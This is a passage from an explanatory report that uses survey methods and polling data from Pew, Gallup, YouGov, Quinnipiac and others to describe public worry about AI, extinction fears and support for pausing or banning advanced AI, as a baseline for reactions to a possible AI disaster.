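# Public Opinion on AI as a Guide to Reactions After an AI Disaster

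## What a survey baseline is and what it can predict

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people think about the technology, the companies that build it and the rules that should govern it. Pollsters have tracked these views with repeated questions since 2021, mostly in the United States. Researchers can use the results as a baseline, which is the state of public opinion before an event, to judge how opinion changes afterward. This report considers AI disasters, meaning events that cause large harm and that the public widely attributes to an AI system or its makers.

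*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies, and a disaster if it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These categories depend only on the damage, but a study of opinion must also consider blame, because people react to what they believe happened. If an AI system brought down a power grid and nearly everyone blamed a storm, the event could meet the OECD's definition of a disaster, but there would be little reason to expect a reaction against AI. There could be a large reaction against AI if people wrongly blamed it for a blackout.

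### Reading a poll

A topline is the percentage of all respondents who gave each answer to a question. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Of these, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

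Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for that survey, to allow for the slightly different percentages that another 3,488 adults would have given. At the usual 95% confidence level, if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin is about 0.98/√*n*, which comes to 3 points for 1,067 people and 1.7 points for 3,488. Pew's 1.8 is slightly larger, presumably because of weighting, which adjusts the sample to match the population's mix of ages, education and so on. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* lists weighting among the things that widen the margin.

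Changes are harder to measure than levels because both polls have sampling error. If two polls each have a margin of 1.8 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.5 (1.8 × √2). Pew's concerned share rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, which could be due to sampling error alone. Changes in the gap between parties are even harder to measure. If two polls each include 1,500 Republicans and 1,500 Democrats, the gap would have to widen by about 5 points from one poll to the next before sampling error stopped being a good explanation, and weighting would raise that figure.

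This arithmetic assumes a probability sample, for which the pollster draws people at random from a list covering most of the population, such as the postal service's list of home addresses. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers recruited through advertisements, reward sites and similar routes, so nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. The American Association for Public Opinion Research therefore calls a margin of sampling error for such a sample misleading, as Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*.

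Opt-in samples are cheap and fast, but pollsters disagree about how much less accurate they are. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based samples, each of about 5,000 adults, and compared the answers with 28 figures from high-quality government sources. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the probability samples missed by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Much of the error in the opt-in samples seems to have come from people who clicked "Yes" to nearly everything. In those samples, 8% of respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability samples.

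Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, object that only about 1.6 to 3.4% of people invited to the most rigorous probability surveys now take part, and that such a small group is unlikely to resemble everyone else. They add that Pew's three opt-in samples used simple quotas when better methods exist. On the other side, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, argue that bots and paid cheats now threaten the viability of opt-in surveys. Both pairs have an interest in the dispute, since Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, a firm that does both kinds of sampling, and Bilgen and Dutwin work for NORC, which runs a probability panel.

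The evidence on bots conflicts. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, paid for by the survey company Prolific, in which Andrew Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% from a thirteenth. Zhang and colleagues, whom Langer cites, found signs of AI bots in 6 to 19.6% of cases across most of the panels they examined. On balance, a probability sample still looks more likely to be accurate, but it can also be wrong. Pew's three probability samples all overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who care about politics are also more willing to answer surveys.

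A steady bias matters less when comparing polls over time. If a firm's volunteers are always 5 points more worried about AI than the public, subtracting the first poll from the second removes the error. But a bias that changes between polls can look like a change in opinion. In a British case that Langer describes, YouGov surveys from 2024 suggested that young adults were returning to church. YouGov later admitted that it had not applied some of its fraud checks properly, and that fraudulent respondents had moved the key result by a few points. An apparent jump in worry after an AI disaster could arise the same way, so it is worth checking whether other firms' polls also show it.

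### The same people or new people

In a repeated cross-section, the pollster asks the same question at intervals and draws a fresh sample each time, whereas in a panel survey the pollster goes back to the same people. Firms also use "panel" for a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, and Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, warn against mixing up the two meanings. Pew's American Trends Panel is such a pool. Its toplines work like a repeated cross-section because they give the national total at each date without linking anyone's answer in 2025 to the same person's answer in 2026.

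The missing link matters because a total can stay almost the same while many people change their answers. Hillygus and Snell note that polls in American election campaigns typically find about 5% of voters undecided, but panel surveys show that it is not always the same 5%. Berelson and colleagues interviewed 760 people in Elmira, New York, about the coming presidential election in August 1948 and again in October. According to their figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Panel Studies*, the Republican share fell by about 6 points, the undecided share rose by about 6, and the Democratic share hardly moved, but 18% of the people had changed their answer.

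Elmira's Democrats also illustrate hardening, in which an attitude becomes more extreme, more firmly held or more important to the person, even if the topline does not move. They made up 24.2% of the sample in August and 23.7% in October, but the number who called themselves strong supporters rose from 62 of 184 to 78 of 180. Two polls that asked only which party people supported would have missed this. The same could happen with AI if people who were mildly worried before a disaster became intensely worried after it, but the polls let them answer only "worried" or "not worried".

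People drop out of panel surveys. The American National Election Studies' 2008–2009 panel lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year. Those who care about the topic are more likely to stay, so a panel on AI would probably end up with too many people who find AI interesting. Repeated interviews can also change the people interviewed. After one survey before the 1964 election, respondents became an estimated seven points more likely to report having voted.

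### Three different predictions

People who ask how a disaster would change opinion on AI may want any of three predictions, and good evidence for one can be useless for another. The first is how far a national percentage would move, such as from 52% to 55% or to 80%. The second is which individuals would be most hostile. The third is whether the public would back a ban, a licensing scheme, lawsuits or nothing new.

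A baseline shows where the national percentage starts and how far it can move. From 52%, concern can rise by at most 48 points, but how far it would actually rise depends on the event. A single reading also doesn't show where opinion was already heading. SSRIC's teaching text on survey methods shows that a ten-point rise between two polls could be part of a long climb, a late jump after a period of no change, or the reversal of a long decline. Only earlier polls can distinguish between these, and there are few on AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots of a single moment. Even Pew, which repeats its questions more than most, has a short record. A table in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) covers nine AI-related questions in four Pew surveys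 from 2021 to 2024, and only two of the nine appear in three of the surveys.

Survey totals do not show how individuals' views changed. For example, if 60 out of 100 people were worried about AI before an event and 70 of the same 100 were worried afterwards, at least two quite different patterns of individual change could have produced those totals.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Worried before | 60 | 60 |
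| Of these, still worried after | 60 (100%) | 45 (75%) |
| Not worried before | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, worried after | 10 (25%) | 25 (62.5%) |
| Total worried after | 70 | 70 |
| People who changed their answer | 10 | 40 |

The toplines are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. In case A, earlier worry predicts later worry very well, because everyone who was worried stays worried and only a quarter of the others become worried. In case B, it predicts later worry poorly, because 75% of the previously worried and 62.5% of the previously unworried end up worried.

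### A simple before-and-after model

Researchers with panel data often summarise this kind of table in one line:

later attitude = constant + weight × earlier attitude + error

A worried person scores 1 and an unworried person scores 0. In case A, the constant is 0.25 and the weight is 0.75, so an unworried person has a 25% chance of being worried later and a worried person has a 100% chance (25% plus 75%). In case B, the constant is 0.625 and the weight is 0.125. Both equations give a later average of 0.70 from the earlier average of 0.6. The test–retest correlation, which runs from 0 (no relation between people's earlier and later answers) to 1 (identical ranking), is about 0.80 in case A and 0.13 in case B.

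If the constant is large, even people who started with no worry tend to end up with a lot. A large weight means that people who differed before the event still differ after it, in the same direction. Both can be true at once. On a worry scale from 0 to 100, a constant of 20 and a weight of 1 would mean that everyone's expected score rises by 20 points and their ranking stays the same. With a constant of 70 and a weight of 0, everyone's expected score is 70, and the baseline doesn't help predict who will be most worried. The error term covers whatever is particular to the person, such as knowing one of the victims or having a bad day when the survey arrived.

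A small weight can come from saturation as well as from churn. Suppose all 60 worried people stay worried and 35 of the other 40 join them. The weight is 0.125, as in case B, but nobody has stopped worrying. When 95 people in 100 give the same answer, little disagreement is left to predict. A question about *how* worried people are would then be more useful.

Noise in the answers also lowers the estimated weight on earlier views, because people tick slightly different boxes on different days without having changed their minds. Bartels, in *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects*, used three rounds of interviews with about 750 Americans during the 1980 presidential campaign to separate noise from real change. If February answers predict September answers as well as June answers do, then the change between February and June was mostly noise. Before the correction,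 the average weight on earlier views of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan was 0.43 from February to June and 0.48 from June to September. After it, the weights were 0.73 and 0.87, so the underlying attitudes were much steadier than the raw answers. However, a forecaster with only one answer from each person has to use something closer to the raw weight, and neither set of figures accounts for a shock on the scale of a disaster. Identifying which people changed is harder still. *Understanding Individual Belief Change* reports that panel data allow it reliably only under very narrow conditions.

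A poll taken before the event measures only the earlier attitude. The constant and the weight have to come from experiments or from panels that happened to survey the same people before and after a comparable accident, and both values might be different for an AI disaster.

### Why policy needs its own questions

People who are worried about AI may want different policies. Of the 70 worried people in the example, 20 might want a ban and 50 a safety test, or the reverse, and the overall share of worried people would be the same. Researchers can use the equation to predict support for a ban from earlier worry, but they have to estimate the weight on worry separately for each policy.

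The timing of the questions also matters. Bartels illustrates this with Zaller and Hunt's study of Ross Perot, the independent candidate in the 1992 presidential election. Among voters interviewed in 1992, distrust of government was associated with support for Perot, with a coefficient of 0.36 in their statistical model. When Zaller and Hunt instead used the same people's answers from 1990, before the campaign, the coefficient fell to −0.01. The most likely explanation is that many people supported Perot first and adopted his complaints afterwards. A pollster who first asked about trust in AI companies the week after a disaster would have the same problem. Distrust might well be associated with support for a ban, but people could have adopted both in the same few days from the same news coverage, and the poll could not show which attitudes they had held before the disaster.

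## How worried people are about AI

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has changed little since the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center has asked the question six times, and the concerned share was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in a survey that ended on 6 August 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Of the 15-point rise since 2021, 14 points came between the second and third surveys, which were less than eight months apart.

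Pew changed its wording early in the series. In 2021 it gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and since then it has asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The new wording can't explain the jump, because Pew was already using it in December 2022, when the figure was still 38%. News coverage is a likelier cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before that survey, and AI was constantly in the news over the following months. No AI disaster happened in that time, so concern can evidently rise a long way without one.

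Between those two surveys, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Excitement has stayed low since. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

The total has been flat since 2023, but the age groups within it have not. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited:

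| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. If roughly 500 people under 30 answered each time, chance alone could shift their figure by about 6 points between two polls, so the rise since 2023 is well outside sampling error and the 8-point rise since 2025 is only just outside it. The share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11% over the same three years. The gap in concern between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 19 points to 4, so there is less reason now than in 2023 to expect young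 adults to start out much calmer than their grandparents if an AI disaster happened.

### A second series that moved differently

Gallup and Bentley University run a yearly survey that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (2025) puts the "more harm" share at 40% in 2023 and 31% in both 2024 and 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it rose back to 39% in May 2026. The 9-point fall from 2023 to 2024 was almost certainly real, since the margins of error were 1.8 points in 2023 and 2.1 in 2024, or about 2.8 for the difference. Pew's concerned share fell by only one point over roughly the same period.

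Both surveys use probability samples of around 3,000 people or more, so poor sampling is not an obvious explanation for the difference. The results differ partly because the questions measure different things. Pew asks how the growing use of AI makes people feel, while Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good. A nurse who finds a chatbot useful at work but dislikes how quickly AI is spreading could truthfully tell Gallup that the harm and good are equal and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited. If many people started using AI in 2024 and found it useful, they could have come to judge its effects less harshly while remaining uneasy about its growing use.

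The middle answer was also more common in Gallup's 2025 survey, where 57% chose "equal", than in Pew's, where 38% chose the middle answer. A bigger middle group probably includes more people who lean slightly one way and could easily change their answer. From 2025 to 2026, Gallup's "more harm" share rose by 8 points, as the middle share fell by 5 and the positive share by 3.

The two series agree more closely on adults under 30 than their totals suggest. Gallup's "more harm" share for this group went from 30% in 2023 to 27%, 36% and then 47%. Pew's concerned share followed almost the same path about 10 points higher, going from 42% to 39%, 47% and 55%. The series differ mostly on older people. If under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, Gallup's figures imply that the "more harm" share among everyone else fell from roughly 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. In Pew's data, concern among people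 over 50 also fell in those two years, but only by 5 to 7 points, and concern among people aged 30 to 49 ended where it began.

Results differ again when the question has no middle option. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In April 2025, the figures were 44% and 38%. Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both.

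In all five probability surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, however the question was worded. But the wording did affect how many were negative. If a journalist used Gallup's 39% as the figure before a disaster and Quinnipiac's 55% as the figure after it, negative views would seem to have risen by 16 percentage points, even if nobody had changed their mind.

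### What people fear

More Americans expect job loss than any other harm from AI. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% thought it would lead to more. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found that 79% expected fewer jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 70% did, up from 56% a year earlier. The share in the Quinnipiac survey was highest among Generation Z, the youngest adults, at 81%.

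Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. Only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, though that was up from 21%. YouGov (2025), whose surveys use an opt-in panel, found that 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, the same share as in July 2023. It also found that the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Most people therefore expect AI unemployment to affect the country rather than themselves, and they can predict it without being particularly afraid.

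People feel more strongly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake video and audio. In the same June 2025 survey, 63% were *very* concerned about AI spreading them, and 50% were very concerned about people becoming more dependent on technology. In February 2026, YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general and found that 84% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, and 76% about government surveillance. Some of that worry must be about phones and social media, so these figures probably overstate worry about AI. Asking people about a list of concerns also inflates worry, because they can easily agree with each one and don't have to choose between them.

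Fear of losing human control is harder to measure because few polls ask about it directly, but Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll has some indirect evidence. Even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% of respondents would rely on the AI alone, while 81% would want both the AI and a human. The poll also found that 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and schedule, and that 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36% in favour. Many people seem to want a human in charge even when the AI is better at the task.

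Americans also worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans, according to Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill. He was commenting on the university's September 2026 poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Extinction

Polls on whether AI could wipe out humanity give results from 16% to 73%, depending on the question. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has repeated the question several times, and MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reported the result from late 2024. In August 2025, YouGov instead asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of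 3,008 registered voters on whether they thought extinction from AI was likely.

| Date | Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | Same | 36% |
| Jun 2025 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| Aug 2025 | YouGov | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
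| May–Jun 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Sep 2026 | Quinnipiac, in Roser | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

YouGov's repeated question is the best guide to how concern has changed. Concern dipped in 2024 and then recovered, much as in the Gallup series. The 3-point difference between April 2023 and June 2025 is within the margin of error of about 4 points that YouGov gives for the later poll. YouGov (2023) also got 43% in November 2023. Overall concern may have risen since, but according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it grew from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives.

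Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that concern rose by 30 points in 15 months, because its poll differed from YouGov's in wording, method and timing. Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that could "potentially threaten human survival", and it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat than about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac uses live telephone interviewers, while YouGov uses online volunteers. Prominent people in the AI industry had also issued warnings the month of Quinnipiac's poll, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) mentions them as the background to another September poll. No pollster varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

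The Argument's 27% is lower partly because being concerned about an outcome is different from believing it is likely. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sensibly be very concerned, as most people would be about boarding a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, and still answer "unlikely" in The Argument's poll. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair, since few people are concerned about something they consider impossible, but many of the 73% may think the risk is small.

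People can also consider something likely without being very concerned about it. In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. An act of God was considered at least somewhat likely to end humanity by 62%, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were close, with 44% considering it likely and 46% concerned.

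YouGov also used the same poll to check whether leading questions had produced its first result. In the first poll, it had asked about concern right after a question on a proposed pause in AI development, and that question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the follow-up, YouGov moved the pause question later and asked only people who thought AI could possibly end humanity how concerned they were. Concern was 46% both times, so the earlier questions probably had little effect.

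Naming a cause can raise the concern people report. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% of respondents were concerned. When it later asked the same people about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. Anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons should logically be worried about extinction, so some of the concern must have come from naming a specific cause. Answers about AI may be inflated in the same way. When people could choose up to three causes from a list of eleven in August 2025, 55% picked nuclear war and only 16% picked robots or AI.

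Other answers suggest that many people have not thought the matter through. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, most thought AI would destroy humanity one day (Android Central, 2025), but 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth must therefore have given both answers. The two views are compatible, since a machine less intelligent than humans could do terrible damage if it controlled weapons, but it seems doubtful that so many people had this in mind. The Argument's voters did not treat extinction as urgent either, as only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

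Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it ending humanity. In YouGov's follow-up poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains some of the gap, because 60% of under-30s were concerned but only 30% of people aged 65 and over were. But Quinnipiac found a similar pattern in general concern about AI in March 2026. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be very excited (12% versus 3%).

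### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a survey of 25 countries that Pew Research Center ran in spring 2025. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Each median is the middle figure when the countries are put in order. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, according to Pew's overview of the same survey. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country surveyed.

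Outside the United States, young people were often much less worried than older people. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. The American age gap was small by comparison. Women were more worried than men in some countries, including the United Kingdom, where 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned.

A larger Pew survey followed in 2026, covering 37 countries. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. The United States ranked third in pessimism about jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

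Within a week of that report, Gallup published a 37-country survey that seemed to contradict it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37. But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also describes high levels of worry in Western countries. The two surveys are easier to reconcile if many people are both hopeful and worried. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) supports that reading, since it found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide and often in the same people.

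Brazil was one of Pew's most concerned countries in 2025. Yet in a poll covered by GZERO Media (2026) on whether AI would make society better or worse, Brazil was among the most positive countries, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India. The United States and Canada were the most negative. Brazilians may well expect large benefits from AI and also find its spread unsettling, and a pollster who asked only one of the two questions would miss one of these attitudes.

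British opinion is closer to American opinion. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. After the industry warnings in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen in Britain too. But in the Western countries YouGov surveyed, only 9 to 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

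*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) provides the widest comparison of job fears, based on answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 60% were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share ranged from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and was 68% in the United States. Some of these answers are old, because fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026 and the American interviews date from 2024.

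Bautista and colleagues also calculated that only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country. Although worry was much more common in the Philippines than in Finland, more than four in ten people in Finland were worried and nearly one in five in the Philippines were not. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular person is worried, but the national totals differ enough that news of the same accident would reach a much more anxious public in the Philippines than in Finland.

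## Support for slowing, pausing or banning AI development

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, and about as many say they would support a temporary pause on the most advanced systems, even though a pause is a much bigger step than objecting to the speed. Polls since 2023 have asked Americans about both mild and drastic proposals, and support doesn't fall steadily as the proposals get stronger. It depends at least as much on which answers people can choose from as on how drastic the proposal is.

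### Too fast

In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) got nearly the same result when it interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities in both parties agreed, though the Democratic majority was much larger.

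The two polls differed more on the other answers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 27% of AP-NORC's respondents answered "about right" and 8% "too slow", which leaves only about 1% without an opinion. In Pew's poll, 16% were undecided, about 15 points more, yet the "too fast" share was just one point lower. People with no firm view of AI's pace may tend to call it acceptable when they have to choose. This is a guess, since the polls also differ in date and wording, but it gives some reason to doubt that Pew's undecided respondents are hidden opponents of AI.

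Other pollsters have found that between half and nearly three-quarters of respondents think AI is moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (May 2026) gives the share as 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports six in ten voters in a Fox News poll, which asked about the use of AI rather than its development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports only half of voters in a poll published on 16 September. AP-NORC began interviewing eight days later and got a figure 14 points higher. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so, as with worry, only repeated polls by the same firm can show a change.

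"Too fast" is also a vague complaint. A teacher who thinks her school can't keep up with chatbots can give the same answer as an engineer who fears that people will lose control of AI systems, and neither has said who should slow down. Some polls ask about the speed of AI development without asking whether it is a problem. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had *expected*, but people who welcome that progress could also give this answer.

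### Slower, at a price

Support for caution is higher when pollsters mention its drawbacks than when they ask only about pace. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that when that year's Axios Harris poll offered a similar choice, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes.

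Mentioning a delay seems to make hardly any difference to the results. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September 2026 what they prioritised most on AI, and 76% chose safety and 12% innovation. That is close to the Gallup and Axios results, although the question didn't mention a delay.

The most likely explanation is that most people don't mind slower AI development, and those who already think AI is advancing too quickly would see it as a benefit. The alternative had a more obvious drawback in both surveys, which was weaker data security in one and mistakes in the other. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so some of the 80% may have been thinking of their medical records and others of machines that nobody can switch off.

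People would probably find it harder to accept falling behind another country. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, at least 59% must have wanted both, and Gallup did not make them choose. AP-NORC had people rate several goals for AI policy separately. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These ratings suggest that people would put human control first, but the survey did not ask them to give up one goal for the other.

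In the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between two approaches to AI, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). One was a careful, controlled approach that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The other was to move as fast as possible so that America would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But that option also promised protection from the country's enemies, so voters could easily have seen it as the more patriotic one, and the result doesn't show that three-quarters of them would let China get ahead.

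### A temporary pause

A pause would demand more of companies, which would have to stop some of their work. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full wording and results of a survey of 1,509 adults, which the firm paid for itself and ran from 30 July to 4 August 2025. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" wanted companies to pause work on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stricter rules existed.

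| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

In total, 67% were in favour and 16% were against. The wording made it easy to agree, since respondents heard that experts had proposed the pause but not that other experts opposed it. Many people in 2025 would also have understood the pause as leaving most existing products alone. Still, strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by seven to one. Even if half of those who somewhat favoured the pause had changed their minds, support would have been about 51%.

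Two polls from 2023 give some idea of how much wording matters. In March, prominent academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. YouGov asked Americans about the proposal in three wordings and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the question with 2,444 adults from Prolific, an online pool of survey volunteers, and adjusted the results to match the population. To put less pressure on people to agree, it said only that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. It also added a short statement of what other technology leaders thought. It found 51% in favour, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

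Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. The counterargument alone probably doesn't explain it, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% in favour and 21% against. Compared with that version, Rethink Priorities found 9 points less support but only 4 points more opposition, while the share who took neither side was 5 points higher. Some of the people who agree to a pause when it sounds well supported may have no real view on it. Rethink Priorities warned that its questions might be producing "pseudo-opinions", meaning answers people make up on the spot about something new to them.

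If a more balanced question had lowered support for a pause in Verasight's survey by the same 9 points, support would have been 58%. This is a rough estimate, because the surveys were two years apart and their methods differed in several ways, but it seems fairly safe to say that a majority supports some kind of pause.

### Banning superhuman AI

Another 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, covers both a pause and a permanent ban. The communications firm interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the 2023 letter. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and were told that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. They also rated 13 possible benefits and 12 possible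 risks of advanced AI, so the briefing was not one-sided.

The firm then asked about development in two ways. In one, people rated several approaches separately. According to Public Citizen, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until companies could prove the technology safe. At least 37% must have supported both, which is consistent, as someone might want a pause first and slow development afterwards. Other answers were contradictory. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both, presumably because they tend to agree with any proposal in a survey.

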